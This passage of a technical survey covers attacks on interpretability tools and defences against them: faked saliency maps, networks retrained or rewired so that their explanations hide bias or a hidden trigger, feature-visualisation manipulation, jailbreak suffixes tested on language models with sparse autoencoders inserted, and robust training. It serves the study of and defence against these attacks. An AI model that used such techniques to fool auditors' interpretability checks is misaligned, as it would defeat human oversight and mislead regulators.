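Tracing might be especially useful against the one-token attacks. In the altered headline, a trace from the sports-related units should lead to "defenses", and a reader could then see that nothing in the headline concerns sport. A trace on the altered car image would lead to thousands of faint pixel changes that a person couldn't interpret. This still needs to be tested on adversarial text, because gradients can be misleading when units switch abruptly on and off.

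Another causal test is to switch a unit off and see how the model's answer changes. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) did this with sentences in which a language model has to supply the right person's name, then repeated the test with different places and objects in the sentences. The effects persisted on average, but some units mattered more after the rewording and others less. One successful intervention therefore doesn't establish what a unit does in every context.

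Interventions can also improve on a written label. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, asked a language model to predict which of two images would activate a vision SAE's unit more. With only a text label, the model was right 59% to 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Example images helped, and pictures showing the effect of turning the unit up and down usually helped a little more.

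### Running the model through an SAE

An SAE is normally used only to analyse a language model, but a developer can also make it part of the model by replacing $h$ with the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ as the input to later layers. Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, did this in six open models and tested them with appended text designed to draw out harmful answers. The median success rate of one standard attack fell from 55.0% to 19.05%, even though the attacker could optimise against the version containing the SAE.

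In Gemma 2 9B, attacks prepared on the model without the SAE worked better as the SAE allowed more active units, and an SAE near the end of the network gave much less protection than an earlier one. But placing it very early made the model more likely to give harmful answers when there was no attack. Saiyed and colleagues think the SAE acts as a bottleneck, discarding part of what the attack relies on.

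This is compatible with the fragility that Li and colleagues found. An attacker who wants a harmful answer has to influence everything the model does after the SAE, while one who wants a false explanation only has to change which units are active, so a model could resist the first attacker but not the second.

Inserting the SAE into the model would, however, settle the doubt about faithfulness that the probes left open. Every later layer would work from the reconstruction $\hat{h}$, so the rest of the model would receive only the active units and their strengths. If an odd token in a business headline activated the units for athletics, the explanation would correctly describe what the model was using but would still be wrong about the headline's topic.

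## Attacks aimed at saliency maps and feature visualisations

A feature adversary changes an explanation only as a side effect of changing the representation. An attacker who wants a particular saliency map can include that map in the optimisation objective and decide separately what should happen to the label. The table compares Sabour and colleagues' objective with the one in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019).

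| | Matching features | Attacking the map |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity to minimise | $\lVert \varphi_k(x) - \varphi_k(g) \rVert^2$ | $\lVert E(x) - E_t \rVert^2 + \gamma\, \lVert f(x) - f(s) \rVert^2$ |
| Held fixed | The weights; each colour value, to within $\delta$ of the source's | The weights; the network's output, approximately |
| Free to change | The output and the explanation | The activations in the hidden layers |

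Here $E(x)$ is the saliency map for the picture $x$, $E_t$ is the map the attacker wants, $f(x)$ is the network's output and $s$ is the source. The constant $\gamma$ sets the weight given to keeping the output unchanged relative to matching $E_t$. The second objective has no perturbation bound, but the search starts at the source, and the resulting changes were hardly visible.

*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, covers attacks that change the explanation but keep the prediction, and attacks that do the reverse. The ten studies it lists on these attacks date from 2018 to 2023 and mostly concern explanations that score parts of the input, such as saliency maps.

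### Keeping the label and changing the map

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for the input change that would alter a saliency map most without changing the predicted label. One version of their attack lowered the importance of the pixels that had originally mattered most, another moved the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and a third drew the map towards a chosen region. In a photograph that the network correctly labelled a trailer truck, changing each colour value by at most 8 out of 255 moved the map's emphasis from the truck to a cloud above it.

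They tested the first two versions on 512 ImageNet photographs with three kinds of saliency map. Both damaged the maps far more than random noise did, although noise was also harmful. After random pixel changes of 8 out of 255, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels were still in the top 1,000 on average. Two unrelated choices of 1,000 pixels from about 50,000 would share about 2%, so the noise didn't completely erase the maps. But anyone who relied on individual pixels could have been misled even without an attack.

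The same paper attacked influence functions, which estimate how much each training image affected a prediction. When pixel values were changed by up to 8 out of 255, an average of only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five. In one example, the classifier became more confident that a picture showed a sunflower, while the images listed as most influential changed from sunflowers to pink and red roses.

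For each of six saliency methods, Dombrowski and colleagues altered 100 randomly chosen ImageNet pictures, aiming to make each one's map match that of another picture. The network, VGG-16, gave every altered picture its original class, and its output typically changed by only about 0.001. The researchers gave a photograph of a dog the map of a cat, and gave another picture a map that read "this explanation was manipulated".

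### Curvature and the smoothing remedy

If the picture changes by a small amount $\delta$, a plain gradient map changes by about $H\delta$, where $H$, the Hessian, is the table of the class score's second derivatives. In a linear model $H$ is zero, so nobody can move the map. Ghorbani and colleagues then consider a model with one non-linear step, $S = q(w^{\top}x)$. If an attacker changes every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction given by the sign of its weight, the map changes, relative to its original size, by

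$$\epsilon\, \|w\|_1\, \frac{q''(w^{\top}x)}{q'(w^{\top}x)}$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. That sum grows with the number of pixels, so many tiny changes add up, as they did for the 10,000-pixel feature. In this small model the same change also does the most to the prediction. Deeper networks separate the two effects, which lets an attacker move the map and leave the label alone.

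Dombrowski and colleagues describe the same weakness geometrically. Pictures with the same class score form a surface, much as points at the same height form a contour line on a map. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface, just as the steepest way uphill is perpendicular to the contour. If an attacker moves the picture along the surface, the score stays the same but the gradient turns, and it turns more where the surface bends more sharply. For example, moving 0.157 along a circle of radius 0.1 turns the perpendicular by 90 degrees, while the same move along a circle of radius 10 turns it by 0.9 degrees.

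For a gradient map $n$ scaled to length 1, they prove that

$$\|n(p) - n(p_0)\| \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\, d(p, p_0) \;\le\; \beta\, C\, d(p, p_0)$$

Here $p$ and $p_0$ are two nearby pictures with the same score, $d$ is the distance between them along the surface, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the strongest curvature nearby. $C$ depends on the weights. The proof covers networks that replace the ReLU with softplus, a smooth curve:

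$$\text{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log(1 + e^{\beta z})$$

As $\beta$ grows, softplus approaches the ReLU's sharp corner and the bound becomes looser.

The bound suggests computing the map on a copy of the network that uses softplus with $\beta$ around 1, leaving the original network unchanged. This recovered the original maps from altered pictures for all six methods. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map directly, but that map was still much harder to manipulate than the ordinary one. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of many noisy copies of a picture, gave similar protection but needed 10 to 50 times as much computation.

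Computing a saliency map from a smoothed copy of the network makes the map steadier but less faithful, because it describes the copy rather than the network that made the decision.

Ghorbani and colleagues also point out that an ordinary gradient map correctly measures how sensitive the score is to tiny changes at one exact picture, both before and after the attack. In that narrow sense both maps are faithful, but they can mislead a user who takes them as the reason for the decision. The network calls both pictures a truck with about the same confidence, so it seems unlikely that it relied on the truck in one and the cloud in the other. Nobody measured the hidden activations in these experiments, though, so the network's reasoning could have changed.

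### Changing the label and keeping the map

An ordinary label adversary often produces a strange saliency map, so a reviewer might use maps to catch altered pictures. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, designed an attack called ADV² to get past such a reviewer. It solves

$$\min_x\; \ell(f(x), c) + \lambda\,\|E(x) - E_t\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x - s\|_\infty \le \delta$$

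where $\ell$ is small when the network confidently assigns the class $c$ that the attacker has chosen. For $E_t$ the attacker can use the map of the unaltered picture.

They tested the attack on two networks, using 1,000 ImageNet pictures for each and four kinds of map. The networks assigned the chosen class in 96% to 100% of cases. To compare two maps, the researchers divided the area highlighted in both by the area highlighted in at least one. This ratio averaged above 0.5 for all four kinds. It averaged 0.65 for the method that looks for the parts of a picture whose removal lowers the score, compared with 0.21 for an ordinary label adversary. On a skin cancer classifier, the average was above 0.62 for every method.

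Zhang and colleagues blame a gap between the classifier and the explanation, which describes only part of what the classifier does. One of the four methods, class activation mapping (CAM), makes the gap easy to see. In networks of the kind they tested, the score for a class is, up to a constant, the sum of the values in its map:

$$z_c = \sum_{i,j} m_c[i,j]$$

The map is then an exact record of how much each position contributed. If ADV² made the network label a car "dog" with a map centred on the bonnet, the network would have found its evidence for "dog" there. But the map doesn't show what pattern the network detected, so a normal-looking map is poor evidence that the network recognised what a person sees there. A person would easily notice a false label on a car, but might miss one on a skin lesion and be falsely reassured by the normal-looking map.

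Pictures that fooled one kind of map often failed to fool another, so Zhang and colleagues suggest using several kinds together. Another possible defence, feature squeezing, simplifies a picture and checks whether the network's output changes. When it simplified pictures with one type of smoothing, it caught at least 98% of the ADV² pictures made for two of the map methods. Once the attack took the smoothing into account, the detection rate fell to 16.5% for one method and 3.4% for the other.

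All three attacks require access to the network's weights. *eXIAA* (November 2025) presents a black-box attack on explanations that works with any type of model, so keeping the weights secret may give less protection than it once did.

### Altering the network behind a saliency map

An attacker who controls the model can manipulate its saliency maps without changing any pictures. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) explains why this works so well. Real data occupy only a thin surface in the space of possible inputs. By a theorem from geometry, it is possible to choose a function's slope freely in the directions that leave this surface while keeping its values on the surface the same.

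Suppose a model has two inputs, and the second is zero in all real data. Then

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \tilde{f}(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 100\,x_2$$

give the same answer for every real case. The gradient of the first is (1, 0) and that of the second is (1, 100), so a gradient map for the second model presents an input that never affects a real decision as by far the most important one.

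*Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (Heo, Joo and Moon, 2019) applied this idea to three ImageNet classifiers. The researchers trained each network further to minimise its usual classification loss plus a penalty that depended on its saliency maps. Some penalties pushed the maps towards the edge of the picture or away from the pixels that had mattered most. Using Grad-CAM to push the maps to the edge worked on 82% to 97% of 10,000 new pictures, depending on the network, whereas an attack that altered pictures would have needed a separate search for each one.

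Another penalty swapped the maps for two classes, so that the map for "African elephant" would highlight a fire engine in the same picture. When layer-wise relevance propagation produced the maps, the swap worked on about 95% of test pictures in VGG19, about a third in ResNet50 and none in DenseNet121.

They also trained a small network on income data and found that its explanations gave high importance to race and sex. Further training removed both from the explanation with essentially no change in accuracy. A regulator who relied on the new explanation would see no sign of the bias.

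The extra training might have changed the network's reasoning as well as its maps, so Heo and colleagues checked for this on DenseNet121. They disturbed the pixels of each picture in order of importance and recorded how fast the class score fell. The scores of the original and altered networks fell almost identically when the pixels followed the original network's ranking. Both scores fell more slowly under the altered network's ranking than when pixels were disturbed in random order. The altered network was evidently still using the old regions, so its new maps were unfaithful. The test covered only one network and one kind of manipulation, but it is the most direct evidence of unfaithfulness for any of these attacks.

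*How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie* (Viering, Wang and colleagues, 2019) achieved a similar result without retraining. The attack added one filter with very large activations to the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, then adjusted a later constant to cancel the filter's contribution. If the filter always outputs 100 and the next layer multiplies this by 100, subtracting 10,000 restores the original score. The derivative with respect to the filter is still large, so Grad-CAM shows whatever picture the attacker stores in the filter. In another version, the map was normal unless the photograph contained a small smiley, which the map then highlighted. A user would have to try a picture with the smiley to discover this.

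Smoothing may help here too. When Heo and colleagues trained VGG19 to produce false SmoothGrad maps, its top-5 accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points. It fell by about one point when they trained it to produce false maps for the methods that use a single gradient.

### False pictures of what a unit detects

Feature visualisation is open to attack for a related reason. It starts from noise and ends with a synthetic image, and neither looks like a natural photograph. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) built networks that treat these inputs differently from natural photographs.

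Their first design, the fooling circuit, uses a detector $e$ that outputs 1 for a natural photograph and 0 for a visualisation. Suppose the unit $F$ responds to feathers and the unit $D$ to doughnuts. A new unit then computes

$$A = \text{ReLU}(D - k\,e) + \text{ReLU}(F - k\,(1 - e))$$

with $k$ a large constant. On a photograph the first term is zero and $A$ behaves like the feather unit. During visualisation the second term is zero, so the search climbs towards a doughnut. The detector was right 99.49% of the time. By attaching such circuits to every unit in the last layer of Inception-V1, the researchers could shuffle all the visualisations or replace them with arbitrary pictures, including the Mona Lisa.

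The second design needs no detector and instead adds a filter that is inactive on every training photograph and turns on only at the much higher activations that visualisation reaches. With this method, visualising each of the 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 produced nearly the same image, although each unit still worked as before on photographs.

An auditor could find such additions by inspecting the architecture. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues, in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, a paper from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, removed that clue by changing only the weights. They train a unit so that its activation forms a smooth hill along the route the search will take,

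$$f(q) = C - \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|q_t - q\|^2$$

where $q$ is the current image, $q_t$ is the image the attacker wants to appear, and $C$ and $\gamma$ are constants. The gradient at every point on the route leads to $q_t$. A second part of the training keeps the layer's activations on real photographs close to their original values.

In a ResNet-50, the manipulated visualisation of the "wolf spider" unit showed features of a Dalmatian with a tennis ball, although the unit still separated wolf spiders from other pictures almost perfectly. Larger networks were easier to manipulate. Among classifiers for the small CIFAR-10 pictures, manipulation reduced accuracy by 30 to 51 percentage points in the narrowest networks and by 2 to 5 in the widest.

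Their CLIP example shows why someone might use the attack. They built a weapon detector on a CLIP vision transformer and trained it on false labels, so that it classified every assault rifle as harmless. Before the manipulation, an auditor who visualised the internal feature for assault rifles would have seen a rifle and could have used that to trace the fault. After it, the visualisation showed a gentoo penguin. The detector still classified every assault rifle as harmless, and its accuracy on other weapons fell only from 99.30% to 98.04%.

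Bareeva and colleagues propose defending against the attack by looking at the real photographs that activate a feature most. For the rifle feature, the top 100 contained no penguins, and the lists from before and after the attack overlapped by 84%. For the wolf spider unit, the overlap was 56%, and the photograph that activated it most showed a Dalmatian. The check works because the attack preserves behaviour on real photographs, but the test collection must include rifles. An attacker could also target the check itself, since Nanfack and colleagues had earlier manipulated which natural images activate a unit most.

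Feature visualisation can mislead even without an attacker. Geirhos and colleagues found that, through the first two-thirds of the layers of an ordinary Inception-V1, the activations for synthetic images of a class differed from those for photographs of the same class about as much as the activations for photographs of different classes differ from each other. They also prove that knowing which images activate a unit most and least isn't enough to predict its activation on other images, unless a great deal is already known about the unit. They recommend using visualisations to suggest ideas about a network, and other methods to confirm those ideas.

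### What a check on the outputs would reveal

The table collects the accuracy of the altered ImageNet classifiers. A range covers several manipulations of the same network.

| Manipulation | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Heo and colleagues, VGG19 | 72.4% | 70.4–72.1% |
| Heo and colleagues, ResNet50 | 76.1% | 73.0–75.9% |
| Heo and colleagues, DenseNet121 | 74.4% | 71.7–73.7% |
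| Viering and colleagues, VGG-16 | 71.59% | 71.59% |
| Geirhos and colleagues, fooling circuits | 69.15% | 68.74% |
| Geirhos and colleagues, silent filters | Not stated | No change |
| Bareeva and colleagues, ResNet-50 | 76.13% | 75.13% |

Detecting a drop in accuracy of one to three percentage points requires the original network for comparison, which an outside auditor usually won't have. Accuracy tests are therefore a weak safeguard against altered models. They are no better against the attacks of Ghorbani and Dombrowski, which don't change each picture's label.

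Feature adversaries and ADV² can be detected from the output because the label is wrong. A person who sees the altered car labelled "dog" knows that something has failed, and a second, unrelated network would probably give a different label. The explanation for the car is usually still faithful, because the error is in the representation and the output is computed from it. Tampering only with the explanation doesn't change how the network makes decisions, so its outputs show no sign of the problem.

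An examiner can still discover what a false explanation was meant to hide by testing the model's outputs. For example, they could give the income model pairs of applicants who differ only in race, or show the weapon detector images of rifles.

### Explanations from someone with an interest in the answer

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that examiners should generally do that. They consider explanations that an organisation produces after a decision, as when a bank tells a customer why it refused a loan. The customer wants grounds to contest the refusal, which the bank doesn't want anyone to have.

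They argue that the bank can pick the explanation that suits it without falsifying anything, because it chooses the method, its settings, the model and often the data that the method uses for comparison. An explanation helps the customer only if it is true, but a complicated model has no single true reason for its decision, and different methods define importance in different, equally reasonable ways.

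They support this with experiments on simple datasets of personal or medical records. Four standard methods gave markedly different explanations of one income prediction by one model. For a credit dataset with 20 features, they found more than 100 different changes per person that would have reversed the decision. On diabetes data, two models agreed on 94% of predictions, but their explanations could differ considerably even for those predictions. These experiments did not include images, but the point about choice probably applies to images too, because an analyst can also choose from many kinds of saliency map.

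Finally, the examiner must be able to run cases through the bank's model to check that the explanations have anything to do with it. Bordt and colleagues argue that once she can do this, she should test the decisions directly and ignore the explanations. They accept that explanations are useful where everyone has the same goal, as in debugging or scientific research. They also expected models that are interpretable by design to be harder to manipulate, though they knew of no research on this. The later replacement of bird prototypes with car parts is evidence against this expectation.

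The argument for ignoring explanations is much stronger for those that the bank supplies, and it goes too far if it includes those that the examiner produces herself. Direct tests find only the faults that she thinks to test for. If she had never tried a rifle on the weapon detector, its accuracy on other weapons would have reassured her, but examining its internal features herself might have led her to the problem.

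*ExpProof* (2025) uses cryptography to let a bank vouch for its explanations without revealing its model. A commitment, which works like a sealed envelope, guarantees that the bank uses the same model for every customer. A zero-knowledge proof guarantees that the bank computed each explanation correctly with a method fixed in advance. If a regulator chose the method and its settings, the bank could no longer pick the explanation that suited it or invent one.

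But the bank would still choose the model. If it had trained the model as Heo and colleagues did before sealing the envelope, the agreed method would produce a false explanation, and the proof would certify that the explanation had been computed correctly.

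## Tests with human viewers and robustly trained networks

Developers can try to prevent feature adversaries by training a network so that its representations agree better with what people see. Otherwise, they depend on someone noticing that the explanation doesn't fit the image. Researchers have studied this kind of training much more than whether people notice the mismatch.

### Training against the worst small change

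Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss small, where the loss $\ell$ is low when the network confidently gives the right label. Robust training minimises the loss that remains after an attacker has made the worst allowed change:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \ell_\theta(x + \delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to the picture $x$, $y$ is the picture's correct label and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation bound. This is called a minimax problem because one search lowers the loss that the other raises. For each batch of training pictures, the software holds the weights fixed and takes a few gradient steps on the pixels to increase the loss. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered pictures. A few steps may miss the worst change, so the trained network isn't guaranteed to resist every change within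 the bound.

This changes what a network learns. If each pixel can shift by up to 0.005, for example, a classifier that relied on the fragile 10,000-pixel feature would have a high loss, so training would favour patterns that survive such shifts.

However, the loss depends only on the network's output. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet-50 networks to sort photographs into nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and fish. The layer before the class scores has 2,048 activations, but the nine scores can depend on at most nine directions in that space. The loss does not directly prevent a small change to the image from moving the representation along the other 2,039, so only experiments can show whether robust training also stops feature adversaries.

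The researchers picked random pairs of photographs and altered one, the source, to match the representation of the other, the guide, at this layer. They set no limit on how much the source could change. In the ordinary network, the altered photograph often still looked like the source. In the robust network, it came to look like the guide, whichever source they used. The method also recovered recognisable pictures when it started from random noise, and when the guide belonged to a class missing from the training data.

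They then limited the Euclidean norm of the change rather than the largest change to any one colour value. A small change brought the ordinary network's representation close to the guide's, but the robust network's came close only when the limit was much larger than the bound used in training. Even under a tight limit, where the robust network's match was poor, some of the guide's features became visible in the picture. If someone attacked the car photograph in a robust network and the explanation mentioned a dog, people could probably see something of a dog in the picture.

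Robust training also simplified two explanation methods. Representation inversion no longer needed Mahendran and Vedaldi's penalty for unnatural images, which Engstrom and colleagues think makes a reconstruction less faithful. Feature visualisation also improved. Maximising one unit's activation in the robust network produced recognisable patterns, such as stripes, which also appeared in the test photographs that activated that unit most.

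Engstrom and colleagues judged all these resemblances by eye. Someone who has just seen the guide may easily find it in a distorted picture, so a better test would use people who don't know what to look for.

### Asking people to recognise model metamers

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) ran such a test in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. In colour vision research, metamers are physically different lights that look the same to a person. A model metamer is an image that differs from a natural image but produces nearly the same activations at a chosen layer of a network.

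To make a metamer, the researchers started with random noise and adjusted it until the network's activations matched those for a photograph. They placed no limits or penalties on how the image looked. They accepted a metamer only if the network gave it the same class as the photograph and its activations matched the photograph's far more closely than those of two random photographs match each other.

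Participants saw a photograph or a metamer, then a burst of visual noise, and chose one of 16 object categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. The main experiments tested ten image networks, five trained on ImageNet and five on larger datasets, with 21 or 22 participants for each group of networks.

Metamers from early layers mostly looked like the original photographs, and people recognised them easily. Recognition fell at later layers and was close to chance at the last ones, although the networks still classified the metamers correctly. Many late-layer metamers looked like noise, and people's wrong answers showed no reliable pattern. Results were similar for four networks trained without labels, for networks trained to rely less on texture, and for two speech recognition networks, where people listened to the metamers and had to identify a word.

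An explanation computed only from one of these late layers might therefore list fur and a snout for an image that looks like noise.

Feather and colleagues tested five robustly trained image networks, and people recognised the late-layer metamers of all five significantly better than those of ordinary networks. Training with random changes of the same size did not have this effect. Adding a smoothness penalty, like Mahendran and Vedaldi's, to the search for an ordinary network's metamers also made them easier to recognise, but less so than robust training did.

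The late-layer metamers of robust networks were still harder to recognise than photographs. The task also makes them seem clearer than they are, because people can often pick the right category from 16 options even when an image is badly distorted. The results support Engstrom and colleagues' view that robust representations are closer to human perception, but a large difference remains.

### Why metamers and feature adversaries test different things

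The search for a feature adversary tests sensitivity by measuring how far a network's representation can move while the picture stays close to its source. The search for a metamer tests invariance, since the picture can change in any way that keeps the representation fixed. A network can do well on one test and badly on the other.

Suppose a representation consists of a single number, the picture's average brightness. If no pixel may change by more than 10 out of 255, the average can't change by more than 10, so an invisible change can't give a night scene the same average brightness as a snowfield. But any noise with the same average brightness as the night scene is a metamer of it, and people would recognise nothing in the noise.

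Now suppose the representation lists all 10,000 pixels of a picture, followed by the 10,000-pixel feature multiplied by 1,000. Only the picture itself has exactly this representation, so its metamers are perfectly recognisable. But the multiplied feature accounts for most of the distance between two unrelated pictures, and an attacker can typically match it by changing each pixel by less than 1 out of 255. That lowers the distance ratio to about 0.1.

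Feather and colleagues found a similar separation in real networks. They compared two modified versions of AlexNet. The first filters out fine detail before shrinking its activations, and the second begins with fixed filters modelled on the primate visual cortex. The two were about equally robust to label adversaries, and both resisted feature adversaries better than the standard AlexNet. But people recognised the first version's metamers much more often than the second's, mainly at intermediate layers.

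Across 26 image networks, robustness correlated with how recognisable the networks' metamers were (0.73), but this mostly reflected the difference between robustly trained networks and the rest. In a separate set of 25 robustly trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. A developer who has shown that a network resists small changes therefore still needs to check which other inputs produce the same internal features.

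Other networks, like people, usually failed to recognise an ordinary ResNet-50's late-layer metamers. In general, the more often other networks recognised a set of metamers, the more often people did too. Much of what a network ignores therefore seems to be specific to that network. In support of this, *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that *ensemble metamers*, which match several networks at once, can be recognisable even when made from late layers.

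### Robust versions of CLIP

Because many tools use CLIP's image encoder, a robust replacement could protect all of them at once. An earlier method, TeCoA, trains the encoder to give altered ImageNet photographs the right class name. This can distort the embeddings of everything outside those classes. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, introduced a method called FARE, which uses no labels:

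$$\min_{\varphi} \sum_i \max_{\|z - x_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \|\varphi(z) - \varphi_{\text{org}}(x_i)\|_2^2$$

Here $\varphi_{\text{org}}$ is the original encoder, which stays fixed, and $\varphi$ is the new one. The inner search alters each picture $x_i$ to move its embedding as far as possible from the original embedding, and training adjusts $\varphi$ to reduce that distance. Since unaltered pictures should also keep their old embeddings, a developer can swap in the new encoder without retraining the tools that use it.

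This objective bears directly on feature adversaries. Suppose that, for both the source and the guide, every allowed change leaves the new embedding within a distance $\tau$ of the original one. If the original embeddings of source and guide are $D$ apart, the triangle inequality gives

$$\|\varphi(\hat{x}) - \varphi(g)\| \ge D - 2\tau$$

for any altered source $\hat{x}$ within the bound. If $\tau$ is a fifth of $D$, the attacker can't remove more than 40% of the distance. In practice nobody knows $\tau$ for a new picture, because training reduces the average loss and uses only ten steps to search for the worst change.

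Schlarmann and colleagues trained the encoder for two passes over ImageNet, which took about 0.2% as much computation as training CLIP. The table gives average accuracy on 13 other datasets, with all bounds out of 255.

| Encoder | Training bound | Ordinary images | Attack, bound 2 | Attack, bound 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | None | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 2 | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
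| FARE | 2 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA | 4 | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE | 4 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

The FARE encoder trained with a bound of 4 lost 12 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary images and still misclassified about two-thirds of images attacked within that bound. The loss varied widely by dataset. Accuracy fell from 99.3% to 96.0% on STL-10, a set of common animals and vehicles, but from 62.6% to 18.3% on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images.

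The encoder was better at stopping an attacker from choosing the output than at keeping the output accurate. Schlarmann and colleagues put it into LLaVA, a vision-language model, and tried to make the model output six chosen sentences, each with 25 images. With the original CLIP, every attempt succeeded within a bound of 2. With the FARE encoder trained at 4, none succeeded within a bound of 2 or 4. But when the attack aimed only to make captions worse, a standard score for caption quality fell from 102.4 to 40.9 within a bound of 4. Similarly, an attacker might fail to make an explanation describe Max but still make it describe the car poorly.

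### Neighbours and reconstructions from robust encoders

Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, ran a test that applies more directly to explanations by example. They built a filter that finds an image's nearest neighbour among 1,500 images labelled safe, unsafe or borderline, and copies that neighbour's label. To get unsafe images past the filter, they altered each one to move its embedding towards those of 16 safe images, changing each colour value by at most 8 out of 255. This is a feature-adversary attack with several guides. A nearest-neighbour explanation would display the same neighbours that the filter uses.

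With the original CLIP, the filter recognised 91.6% of unsafe images before the attack and 4.2% after it. With a FARE encoder, the figures were 92.2% and 75.0%, although the attack's bound was twice the one used in training. The FARE encoder gave less protection against attacks designed to make safe images look unsafe, which reduced the share of safe images labelled correctly from 88.6% to 50.6%.

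Croce and colleagues also compared the encoders with human judgements of similarity. People looked at a reference image and two others, and chose which of the two was more like the reference. On unaltered images, the original CLIP agreed with them 87.2% of the time and the FARE version 90.6%. An attack within a bound of 4 out of 255 reduced agreement to zero for the original and to 74.3% for the FARE version. On this task, unlike ordinary classification, robust training improved accuracy even without an attack.

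Inverting the original CLIP's embeddings without penalising unnatural images produced meaningless noise. Inverting the robust encoder's embeddings produced recognisable subjects and colours, and sometimes legible text. Starting the search from different noise mostly shifted or mirrored the picture, so images to which this encoder gives similar embeddings also tend to look alike to people.

More recent methods still trade accuracy for robustness. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) describes training on altered web images together with their captions. In a preliminary test on a smaller CLIP encoder, this method averaged 56.1% accuracy over 14 datasets on ordinary images and 33.6% under a strong attack with a bound of only 1 out of 255. Zhang and colleagues' attacks on multimodal encoders allowed 16 out of 255, four times the largest training bound in the table. Some protection may extend beyond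 the training bound, as it did for the filter, but each larger bound needs its own test. Changes to the text need separate protection, and *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) argues for making CLIP's text encoder robust too.

### When a person can see that something is wrong

Robust training leaves many attacks possible, so it matters whether people would notice them. *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, 2021) presents a framework for when an attack could deceive someone who sees the input, the label and the explanation. In this framework, deception depends on how well the person can judge the input, whether the input is ambiguous, and whether the person can act in time. The paper does not test the framework on people.

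Anyone who looks at the altered image of a car can see that the label "dog" is wrong. Vadillo and colleagues expect that an attacker could deceive a capable viewer only with an ambiguous image, for instance by choosing one that contains both a car and a dog and making the explanation highlight the dog.

A viewer who recognises that the label is wrong can still misunderstand what caused the error. A developer who sees the altered car beside three photographs of dogs might conclude that the network confused the car's shape with a dog's, and spend weeks collecting more photographs of cars to fix the wrong problem.

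Stock and Cisse (2017), in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, tested how explanations affect whether people accept wrong labels. They altered ImageNet photographs to change ResNet-101's answer to any other class, using at most ten small gradient steps. Five online workers then judged whether the new label was relevant to each picture. At least four of the five accepted it for 22% of the pictures when they saw the whole image, and for 31% when they saw only the parts that LIME, an explanation method, marked as most important.

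Stock and Cisse conclude that explanations reduce the harm from such errors, because they help people see why a label is reasonable. In one example, the network labelled a jeep with a red cross on it an ambulance, and the explanation showed the cross. But they also found cases where the label looked wrong for the whole picture and the cropped explanation made it seem plausible, which is a disadvantage for users who need to catch errors.

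The 22% doesn't measure how many people the attack deceived. ImageNet gives each photograph one label even if it shows several things, so a label counted as an error can still be correct. By the same four-out-of-five rule, workers accepted about 58% of the network's errors on unaltered photographs. The attack also pushed the network toward whichever wrong class was easiest to reach, often a sensible one. A feature adversary matched to an unrelated guide would usually produce a less believable label. Because workers saw the explanation instead of the whole picture, the study doesn't show what happens when people can compare the two.

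Other studies altered the explanations themselves. *Deceptive AI Explanations* (2020) reports that altered Grad-CAM explanations of text classifiers deceived people in an experiment with 200 participants. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), manipulated explanations led people to make more unfair decisions. Participants rated these explanations about as transparent and useful as ordinary ones, and in most tasks they generally noticed nothing abnormal. People can therefore miss a false explanation, at least when the input doesn't plainly contradict it.

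### Ambiguous medical images

A medical scan may be ambiguous, in which case a matching explanation could make a wrong label more believable. Vadillo and colleagues also describe an attack that confirms an existing human error. If a doctor has misread a scan that the model would classify correctly, the attacker alters the scan so that the model agrees with the doctor and no conflict appears.

*A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021) suggests that experts may easily catch attacks that use invisible noise, because the wrong diagnosis won't fit what the scan still shows. This is plausible for a clear tumour, but less so for a borderline scan on which experts would disagree anyway.

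In their own experiment, they trained a generative network to make visible changes to mammograms, adding or removing signs of cancer. The altered images changed the diagnosis in 69.1% of the cases that the diagnostic model had originally got right. Five breast imaging specialists, asked to tell real images from fakes, identified between 29% and 71% of the fakes. After studying 100 pairs of real and altered images, the two most experienced specialists became worse at recognising real ones.

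So experts can miss changes to the tissue they are trained to examine. But the experts in this experiment didn't see the model's diagnosis or an explanation, so it doesn't show whether an explanation would have made them more or less suspicious.

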